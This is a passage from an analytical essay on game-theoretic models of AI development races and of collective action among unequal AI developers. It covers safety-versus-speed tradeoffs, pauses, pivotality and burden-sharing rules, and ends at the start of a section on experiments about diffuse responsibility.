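If all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to consider the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to overtake it, and *s* − Δ is then also its chance of success. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It does better by overtaking only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is big enough. A leader with a very small lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

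The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The other patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and hostility is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

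The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, so they can't be read as forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative, but it also depends on the rules of the race.

### When the better team doesn't always win

Emery, Park and Trager question two of those rules in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft of a paper published in 2024. One is that the slightest edge guarantees victory. In their two-player model, better performance only makes victory more likely, and a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much more likely. With a logistic formula, for example, a team that pulls 0.1 ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent if *m* is 2, and to 99 per cent if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

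The main result of one such model is that publishing teams' capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a tiny lead settles the race. Publication leads teams that are far apart to compete less and teams that are close to cut corners. When a tiny lead is enough to win, close rivals cut so many corners that the second effect outweighs the first. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps little even in a close race, so most teams that know their relative position choose more safety. A team that can't see its rival's capability doesn't know whether the race is close, and remains willing to risk cutting corners. Whether AI companies should reveal their progress to one another therefore depends on how much a small lead affects the outcome, which nobody has measured.

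They also question the rule that only the winner can cause a disaster. They make the danger depend on a weighted sum of both teams' precautions and find that, for plausible weights, the danger grows as the loser's precautions count for more. One reason is that losers tend to be weaker teams, which skimp more on precautions. The other is that each team can free ride on the other's precautions.

### Five things that favour cooperation

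Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a simpler game, in which two companies each choose between developing responsibly (cooperating) and not doing so (defecting). A company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

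*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five factors corresponds to one of the five letters. If *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half. The table changes one value at a time.

| Factor | Change in the example | Cooperating pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | 1/2 |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 1/3 |
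| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

Policies often change several payoffs at once. A fine for unsafe products lowers both *c* and *d*, and customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because liability and regulation already make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures. By contrast, when two AI companies are close competitors, each has more to gain from defecting while the other cooperates.

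Trust alone can't make cooperation the better choice if the payoffs are bad enough. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Rapoport's argument (3, 0, 5 and 1), a company does better by defecting whatever the probability *p* that the other company cooperates. A penalty of 2.5 for defecting would make cooperation better whatever the other company does.

More trust can even weaken the case for cooperating, according to the paper, in games where each player does best by choosing differently from the other. The five-developer game is partly like this, because a developer that trusts the other four to adopt has a selfish reason to refuse.

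### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

The strongest case for racing is that a country or company should speed up whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They are mainly concerned with states. They begin with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revise them in three steps:

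| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These models assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because speed leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Laws and treaties also take time. They would be needed even if engineers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, since a controllable system could still be misused or provoke a war.

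The payoff of racing alone falls because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. That may require a long lead, and rivals who fall behind could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. The payoff of mutual restraint rises because states that hold back could share safety research and check on one another. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

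After the first step, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but at these payoffs it is still never worse than holding back, since it gives the same 3 against a rival that holds back and a better result against one that races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which adds the gains from cooperation. Some of those gains come from verified agreements, so an actor that holds back without an agreement might not receive them.

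Even in a stag hunt, holding back is better only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. With the final payoffs, the chance of that must be above one third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the chance would have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on the order and not on the specific numbers, so their argument doesn't establish how likely the rival's restraint has to be.

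They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. They argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, while holding back leaves room to negotiate with it or deter it. In their table, racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, but they add that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination. If so, holding back could be better even against such a rival, provided it made extinction less likely.

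### A frontrunner, a laggard and a moratorium

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a state to stop racing. Two states compete for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe (*s* = 1), or races at *s* = 0.85, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

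The frontrunner leads by Δ. If both make the same choice, it wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and σ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a state that pauses gives a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Comparing payoffs shows that the frontrunner should pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races when

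*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For the laggard, *P* replaces 1 − *P*. Its thresholds are higher because it is more likely to lose if both pause, and so has more to gain by cutting corners. Some values make the formulas concrete:

| State | *W* | σ | Pauses if its rival pauses when *C* is at least | Pauses even if its rival races when *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
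| Either of two equals | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Either of two equals | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead | 1 | 0.1 | any cost | 1.35 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 1 | 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both race if each thinks losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If each thinks it is more than 8.86 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

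When states are unequal, the frontrunner can end up pausing while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If *C* is 2, the frontrunner in the table pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races even if the frontrunner pauses. Once *C* passes 3.56, the laggard also has reason to pause, since it knows the frontrunner will.

A smaller advantage for the winner and greater uncertainty (σ) both make pausing easier to justify. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, even if both pause. So σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and a "moratorium" in the model is closer to slow, safe development than to a ban.

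The 15 per cent figure is also an assumption, loosely based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes such as extinction. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, the threshold for two equals to pause together would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, and the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.86 to 5.16. The paper also cites polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. But we cannot tell from a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans say AI threatens humanity whether a government's *C* is nearer 1 or 10.

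### Firms that can watch and respond

States and companies can change course when they see what a rival does, but a model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

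If both developers race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the effective rate of disaster is below this difference, racing is worth the risk to them and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown. When the rate is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed. Between these two cut-offs, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

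In the middle range, both firms would rather they both went slowly, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. In one example, a leader that waits for a rival bent on racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. It would gain from waiting if it expected the rival to slow down after catching up.

The threat of a future race can deter both firms from cheating if each soon finds out what the other is doing. The less dangerous the race, the sooner they must find out. With the growth figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, a firm's hidden progress must become visible within 0.61 units of time. If the disaster rate is 0.6, the limit is about 0.09.

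### Whether AI development is a tragedy of the commons

Calling AI development a tragedy of the commons assumes that a company's interest in speed differs a good deal from society's. One could object that the difference is small, because a catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, which gives the company a strong reason to avoid one. Customers also don't pay for the full benefit they get from better AI, so a company that considers only its revenue might even move too slowly.

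One reply is that a company counts its own losses from a disaster and ignores everyone else's. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives each player a chance of winning that depends on its share of total performance, and a separate cost if there is a disaster. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win, only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster would cost each of them twice the value of the prize. A company that makes its system one percentage point safer then has an expected gain of (1 + 2)/3, or 1 per cent of the prize. The expected gain for all three companies together is (1 + 6)/3, or about 2.3 per cent. If the public would also lose a hundred times the prize, the total expected gain is nearly 36 per cent.

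The prize for being first also sets the companies against each other, because what one gains by arriving earlier, another loses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of this competition using a model of three laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

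Removing the prize closes more than nine tenths of that gap in risk, even if each laboratory still ignores the harm its speed does to the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the prize closes 69 per cent of the gap. The objection is therefore partly right, because without a contest, fear of their own ruin would bring these laboratories much of the way to the pace that is best for them as a group.

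The real strength of the contest is unknown. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to the value that makes them choose that half. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value does. The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 per cent in the more dangerous case and 44 per cent in the other.

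The 69-month pace is best for the laboratories but may not be best for anyone else, because Gan leaves out customers' gains and the public's losses. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk range, both firms prefer a race and have no collective action problem with each other, but the public may still have a serious complaint against them that an agreement between the firms wouldn't settle.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

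The models differ on whether a single developer's choice can make no difference to the risk, mainly because they combine the developers' choices differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and both racing, one can stop completely without lowering the risk, because the other advances the frontier at the same speed. If one firm is ahead, it lowers the risk by stopping, at least until its rival catches up.

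In the 2013 model, one team's restraint does little to prevent disaster when there are many teams. If five fully hostile teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, and μ = 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one of them switched to total safety, its chance of winning would fall from 20 to about 3 per cent, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 60 to 58 per cent. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.08 to 0.03. If all five switched, there would be no disaster and each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.20.

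In the moratorium model with two equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a lone pause has a little more effect. The state that pauses still wins 18 per cent of the time, so the risk falls from 15 to about 12 per cent. But it gives up most of its chance of winning, so it pauses alone only when *C* is at least 8.86.

Gan instead adds up the dangers from all the laboratories, so each can reduce the total by slowing down. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way, and the total falls much less than it would under a rule for all. The rivals' response depends on the form of the prize, and Gan warns that it may not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint.

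## Developers that differ in resources, incentives and position

So far the five developers have been interchangeable, and any four of them could secure the safeguard. If some have far more computing power than others, it matters which four adopt the safeguard.

### Five unequal developers

The developers, A, B, C, D and E, have weights of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, which might stand for their shares of the computing power used to train frontier systems. The safeguard now works only if its adopters' weights add up to at least 80.

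If all five adopt, the total is 100. Without A it would be 60 and without B it would be 75, so both are pivotal. Without C it would be exactly 80, and without D or E it would be higher still. The contribution of each of the three smaller developers is therefore superfluous.

The situation changes if each developer thinks that each of the others will independently adopt with probability 0.5. Each developer then faces 16 equally likely combinations of choices by the other four. The safeguard can't succeed without A and B, which supply 65 between them. C can supply the missing 15 alone, or D and E can supply it together. A is therefore pivotal in the 5 cases where B adopts and either C or both D and E do too. B is also pivotal in 5 cases, by the same reasoning. C is pivotal in the 3 cases where A and B adopt and at least one of D and E does not. D and E are each pivotal in only one case, where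 A, B and the other of the two adopt and C does not.

To compare these chances with what the developers pay, keep the total benefit at 15 and the total cost at 5, and divide the cost in proportion to weight:

| Developer | Weight | Chance of being pivotal | Cost of adopting | Expected benefit to all five, per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5/16 | 2 | 2.34 |
| B | 25 | 5/16 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
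| C | 20 | 3/16 | 1 | 2.81 |
| D | 10 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| E | 5 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

E has a fifth of B's chance of being pivotal but also a fifth of B's cost, so its impartial reason to adopt is just as strong per unit spent. "We are too small to matter" is a poor excuse if a company's costs are small too, but a better one when the safeguard costs every company the same. If D and E each had to pay 1, adoption by either would bring the group an expected benefit of 0.94, slightly less than the cost.

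Political scientists measure voting power with the same calculation, which the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Power doesn't rise smoothly with weight. D has twice E's weight but the same chance of being pivotal, because that chance depends on which gaps left by the others a developer can fill. E can fill only one, the gap of 5 that remains when A, B and D adopt. If E's weight grew from 5 to 9, that would still be the only gap it could fill.

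If E's weight doubled to 10, the total would rise to 105. If success still required 80 per cent of the total, now 84, E's chance would stay at 1/16. If it still required 80 units, A, C, D and E could succeed without B, and E's chance would rise to 2/16.

A small member can even have no power. With a weight of 4, E could never be pivotal, because the other weights are all multiples of 5 and any combination that falls short of the threshold does so by at least 5. Luxembourg was in this position in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers between 1958 and 1972, on decisions that needed only 12 of the 17 votes. Its single vote could never change the outcome, because every other country had an even number of votes.

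Treating decisions as coin tosses is a strong assumption. If each of the others adopts with probability 0.9, A's chance of being pivotal rises to 0.88, while C's falls to 0.15 and E's is 0.07. If every developer is pessimistic and puts that probability at 0.1, A's chance is about 1 in 90 and E's about 1 in 1,100. The argument from expected difference then gives none of the five enough impartial reason to adopt, whatever its size.

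Inequality makes the best collective plan easier to identify. Identical developers had five equally good plans and no obvious way to choose between them. Here the best plan is for A, B, D and E to adopt, which reaches exactly 80 at a cost of 4. A, B and C would also succeed, but at a cost of 4.25. C, the third-largest developer, is therefore exempt only because of how the numbers add up, and E is as pivotal as A because the plan has no margin. The other four might well think C should pay them something.

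Differences between developers weaken the symmetry argument most. A knows that if it refuses, the safeguard will fail, while E knows that its own choice changes the outcome in one case out of sixteen. Because they face different problems, E can't work out what it should do and infer that A will do the same.

### Why large members tend to pay more

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argues that large members of a group end up providing for the small ones. It uses the example of two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both pay the same price for defence, but Big Atlantis values it more. If each ignores what it has already spent, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have bought alone. Little Atlantis would have bought less than that for itself, so it buys nothing.

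Suppose the five developers can spend any amount on shared safety research. In the earlier example of such spending, each got a benefit of twice the square root of the total. Here the combined benefit is the same for any given total, but it is divided in proportion to weight, so A gets 40 per cent. A would pay for 4 units by itself, B for about 1.6, and the others for 1 or less. Once A has paid for 4, no other developer has a selfish reason to add anything. A pays the whole cost for 40 per cent of the benefit, and its net gain is 4. B gets a smaller benefit but pays nothing, so its net gain is 5.

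Inequality still helps the group. The five equal developers provided only 1 unit in total, while the unequal developers provide 4. The collective optimum is 25 units in both cases.

Olson and Zeckhauser compared this prediction with NATO's military budgets in 1964. By their figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined national product and about 71 per cent of their defence spending. It spent 9 per cent of its product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. The pattern was loose. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest rate of spending, at 7.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and its rate of spending is about 0.5 with Portugal and 0.7 without it.

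The burden of restraint can also fall unevenly. Zeckhauser later pointed to the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately large cuts to keep the price up. Cutting oil production is closer to slowing down AI development than military spending is, but Saudi Arabia still has the oil it leaves in the ground, whereas an AI company that gives up a lead of a few months may not get it back.

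The theory fits AI best where one developer can produce something that all of them use, such as a better method of testing models. A company with many customers and a reputation to protect might pay for this even if its rivals contributed nothing. Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to states, where a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else. They warn, however, that great powers acting separately could intensify the race and undo some of that benefit.

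Olson and Zeckhauser's model fits badly where the largest developer can't do the work for the others. Developer A has only half the weight that the safeguard needs. Under the weakest-contributor rule, A could double its own protections without fixing a loophole in E's. Olson and Zeckhauser also use "larger" to mean placing a higher absolute value on the shared good, which isn't the same as having more computing power. The biggest AI company may have the most to lose from a disaster, but it may also have the most to gain from winning.

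In their theory, contributions aren't disproportionate when a country spends all of any increase in its income on defence, because it then doesn't want to cut back when an ally does more. They think this may happen in an all-out war. Britain's war effort, for example, didn't shrink between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. Developers that feared a catastrophe enough might also keep up their safety work as others did more, though such developers would be unlikely to want to free ride anyway.

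### How wealth affects who contributes

In the Atlantis example, the cost of contributing doesn't depend on how rich a country is. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, modelled people who divide their wealth between a public good and things they keep for themselves. They found that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged. A larger redistribution can change the total by changing who contributes.

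Suppose each developer's wealth equals its weight, and each wants to maximise its spending on itself multiplied by everybody's total spending on safety research. A contributor then does best when it keeps an amount equal to that total, so a developer whose wealth is below the total gives nothing. A and B have 65 between them. If each keeps an amount equal to the research total, that total is a third of 65, or 21.67. A gives 18.33 and B gives 3.33. C has only 20, so it gives nothing, and D and E give nothing either.

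If 2 units of wealth move from A to B, A gives 2 less, B gives 2 more, and nothing else changes. This result holds as long as the transfers are among contributors and nobody loses as much as they were giving, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in their review of the theorem, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Contributors with the same tastes also end up equally well off. Although A started with 40 and B with 25, each keeps 21.67.

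If all five had 20 instead, they would all contribute, but the total would fall to 16.67. If one developer had all 100, it would spend 50, which is also the best total for the group. Concentrated wealth can produce more of a public good because a rich contributor has less reason to wait for others to contribute.

The rich developer's contribution also makes less difference than it appears to. If A committed to giving one unit more than its 18.33, B would cut its contribution by half a unit, so the total would rise by only half a unit. An estimate of the expected difference that held B's spending fixed would therefore be twice as high as it should be. Once A had added 6.67 units, B would stop contributing, and each further unit from A would raise the total by a full unit.

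Developers that contribute nothing might do better by paying a contributor. Faias and colleagues report a result by Cornes and Sandler in which one of three people funds a public good and the other two each give that person a dollar. If the extra funding is worth more than a dollar to each of the two givers, all three people gain. Neither giver would pay alone, so they need an agreement. Such an arrangement could suit small AI companies that have no serious safety research of their own.

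The theorem is a reasonable starting point for general research budgets but a poor guide to computing power, because moving chips from A to B shrinks A's lead as well as its budget, and the size of the lead affects how both companies behave. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the theorem also depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on relative prices. An AI company that hires a large share of the world's safety researchers can hardly assume that it won't affect their pay. Barbieri and Malueg find that when people have private information, others may respond to a contribution by cutting their own by more or less than that amount. Companies know much more about their own safety spending than about their rivals', so the exact offset in the example shouldn't be taken literally.

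### Lead over rivals

A company's place in the race can matter more than its size. Suppose a leader is about to build a dangerous new system, a runner-up is 4 months behind and a third developer is 9 months behind. Each can pause for 12 months. If only the leader pauses, the runner-up builds the system 4 months after the leader would have. If the runner-up pauses as well, the delay is 9 months, and if all three pause, it is 12. If the leader continues, pauses by the other two delay nothing.

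If each of the other developers pauses with probability 0.5, the leader's pause adds an expected 7.25 months of delay, the runner-up's adds 3.25 months, and the third developer's adds 0.75 months. The argument from expected difference is therefore strong for the leader and weak for the third developer, at least if the danger comes from whoever gets there first. If the dangers from separate systems add up, the third developer's pause removes some risk even when the leader does not pause.

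The leader's reason to pause also depends on how far ahead it is. With a lead of one month instead of four, pausing would cause a delay of one month if nobody joined. Estimating that delay requires converting gaps in test scores or computing power into time. Trailing developers may catch up faster than their past progress suggests if they can copy methods the leader has already shown to work.

The collective-optimum argument still holds, since all three developers can achieve more together than separately, but the leader would have to act with less assurance than the others because nothing they do helps until the leader stops. Symmetry breaks down because the companies want different agreements. A pause that starts for everyone on the same day preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability would stop the leader now and let the third developer keep working for nine months.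 In the moratorium model, too, the laggard needed to think disaster much worse than the frontrunner did before it would pause.

### Investors, governments and published models

Pressure from investors makes restraint more expensive for a developer without changing what the restraint achieves. If investors respond to a safeguard by moving their money to a rival, the developer loses that money but the industry doesn't. A developer that weighed everyone's interests equally should therefore ignore most of this loss when deciding whether to adopt the safeguard, unless the rival would spend the money more dangerously.

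Investor pressure on one company may have a larger indirect effect, through the other developers. In the game with five identical developers, if investors reduce one company's chance of adopting from 0.5 to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.5, each of the other four has its chance of being pivotal fall from 0.25 to 0.15. Investors who discourage one company therefore weaken the expected-difference argument for all of them. The best joint plan hardly changes, but executives whom investors can replace may be unable to promise their part in it. The argument from symmetry also weakens, because two chief executives who reason identically might still answer to owners who want different things.

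Laws can strengthen a small developer's reason to act. If a government requires A and B to adopt the safeguard, C's chance of being pivotal rises from 3/16 to 3/4, and D's and E's from 1/16 to 1/4. But if another government forces B to refuse, the others can reach only 75, so their contributions achieve nothing. The collective-optimum argument must then start from what the law allows each company to do. The case for symmetry is weaker too, since B's compliance reflects its government's orders and gives the others very little evidence of how B reasons.

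How a developer releases its model affects how it can contribute to collective safety. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model after release. A company that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies, and people who download them may be able to remove the protections, so its main opportunity to contribute comes before publication.

The least protected capable model sets the level of safety against misuse, so the open developer may be pivotal while its closed rivals are not. This strengthens the expected-difference argument for the open developer and weakens it for the others. The open developer would also find a conditional commitment hard to keep, because it can't withdraw a published model when its rivals break the agreement, or restore protections once they resume complying. A good joint plan might have the open developer delay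 publication and the closed developers restrict access, in which case neither group should simply copy the other.

### Belief about the risk

Some developers may think the danger is small. Suppose a developer assigns probability *q* to the safeguard preventing real harm, and thinks it worthless otherwise. In the game with identical developers, where each adopts with probability 0.5, the expected benefit of its adopting is 3.75*q*, summed over all five. The developer loses 1 by adopting, so the impartial case for doing so holds only if *q* is above about 0.27. A developer with *q* at 0.5 should adopt and one with *q* at 0.1 should refuse, even if both care equally about everyone.

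The developers will also disagree about the collective optimum. Four adoptions cost 4 and bring an expected benefit of 15*q*, so the plan is worthwhile if *q* is above the same threshold of 0.27. A sceptical company may believe it is declining to join a mistake, while its worried rivals see it as a free rider. The rivals' appeals to fairness will carry little weight until they have answered the company's doubts.

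This kind of disagreement about risk probably weakens the symmetry argument more than the other five differences do. Companies of different sizes can still follow the same rule, even if it requires different actions from each, but a company that acts because it is frightened can infer almost nothing from its own decision about what an unworried company will do. The disagreement also means that the least worried companies continue when the others stop. Each company has some reason to ask whether its rival knows something it doesn't, and sharing test results could bring their estimates closer, but it would not remove disagreements that come from how much each stands to earn.

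### Three ways to divide the work

One response to inequality is to ask each developer for a fair share instead of the same act. In the earlier example, the developers had weights of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. Here those weights are capacities, the most that each developer could spend on a joint safety effort that needs 80 units, and each can give part of what it has.

Equal shares would be 16 each, which D and E can't provide. If they give everything they have, and the rest is split as evenly as possible, C must give everything too. Under proportional shares, each gives 80 per cent of its capacity. A capacity-based rule could first let every developer keep 2 units to stay in business and then take the same fraction, eight ninths, of whatever is left:

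| Developer | Capacity | As equal as possible | Proportional | Capacity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22.5 | 32 | 33.8 |
| B | 25 | 22.5 | 20 | 20.4 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7.1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.7 |

Equal treatment is hard on small developers because it takes everything from C, D and E, but little more than half of what A has. Proportional shares look fairer, but giving up 80 per cent might ruin a company with 5 units and only inconvenience one with 40. The capacity-based rule addresses this problem but leads to disputes over how much a company needs.

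Shares could also be judged by comparing each developer's costs with its benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser make this kind of comparison, but they don't recommend that members actually pay in proportion to what they gain. If all five developers benefited equally from safety, this standard would again give equal shares. Each developer's share could also depend on the danger it creates, which seems more natural when contributing means holding back. A company's ability to hold back depends on its lead as well as its money.

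All three columns add up to exactly 80, so every developer is pivotal if the others do their part, and none can excuse itself by saying its contribution is superfluous. Dividing the work exactly also makes the plan fragile, because if each developer has an independent 0.9 chance of keeping its promise, the plan succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. No margin could make up for losing A or B, but asking everyone for 84.2 per cent of capacity instead of 80 would allow the group to succeed without E. E's contribution would then be superfluous when everybody else delivers.

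### Whether a more abstract description restores symmetry

The five developers can make the same choice if they choose a rule that applies to all of them, such as "give 80 per cent of your capacity", rather than an amount such as "give 32 units", which applies only to A. Each developer's position then determines what the rule requires of it. The agents with serial numbers in the volunteer's dilemma solved their problem this way, and Roemer's multiplicative equilibrium similarly allows for unequal contributions.

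Each developer can pick the rule that suits it. A's contribution is smallest under equal shares, B's under proportional shares, and D's and E's under the capacity-based rule. C's is equally small under the proportional and capacity-based rules. Suppose all five sincerely promise to "do their fair share", and each then applies the rule that favours it. They give 22.5, 20, 16, 7.1 and 2.7, which comes to about 68, so the effort fails even though every developer has done what it called fair.

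A rule can be worded generally and still be written to favor one developer. For example, "Any developer with more than 30 units may refuse" exempts only A, because only A has that many. The argument that careful companies should speed up has a similar weakness, because each company decides for itself whether it is careful.

A natural fix is to ask which rule a developer would want if it didn't know which of the five it would be. That rules out the exemption for A, since a developer with an equal chance of being in each position would expect to lose from it when A's refusal makes the whole effort fail. It doesn't settle how to divide the work. All three rules require 80 units in total, so a developer that counted only units would expect to give 16 under any of them. If it wanted to minimize the average fraction of capacity it would give up, it would choose the capacity-based rule, at 74 per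 cent, over the proportional rule at 80 and the equal one at 89. If it wanted to limit the worst fraction it might have to give, it would choose the proportional rule. The developers could still argue for whichever measure of the burden suited them.

How serious this problem is depends on what the symmetry argument is for. A developer that wants to predict its rivals can't choose the description freely. It has to discover which rule they are actually using, because its own choice is evidence about theirs only under that rule. Experiments in which people start with unequal sums offer some evidence about the rules people use, though not about the rules companies use. A developer that wants a moral standard can defend a rule by showing that the features it relies on, such as capacity or danger created, bear on why the work is needed and who can do it. A rule based on the location of a company's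 head office would fail that test, but several rules would pass, and the developers would have to negotiate between them.

All three rules require at least 22.5 units from A and at least 2.7 from E, and none allows any developer to give nothing. Even without an agreement, a company that can't tell which rule is fair may still know that its present contribution is too small under all of them.

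## Experiments on people whose choice may not matter

A company that says its restraint would change nothing may be right, or it may be looking for an excuse. Experimenters can't settle which, but they can give some people a choice that probably won't matter and others a choice that certainly will, and compare what they do. The results are evidence of how people behave, not of whether they have good reason to.

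### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy young mouse. Anyone who refused got nothing. According to the working-paper version (Falk and Szech, 2017), the 252 participants were mostly students in Bonn, and they first watched a video of mice dying from gas. Of the participants, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse, which lived if they refused. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Each member who agreed got €10, and if even one agreed, all eight of the group's mice died.

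Among people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent agreed to the killing. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, and since one was enough, every mouse in every group died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable and would have gassed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

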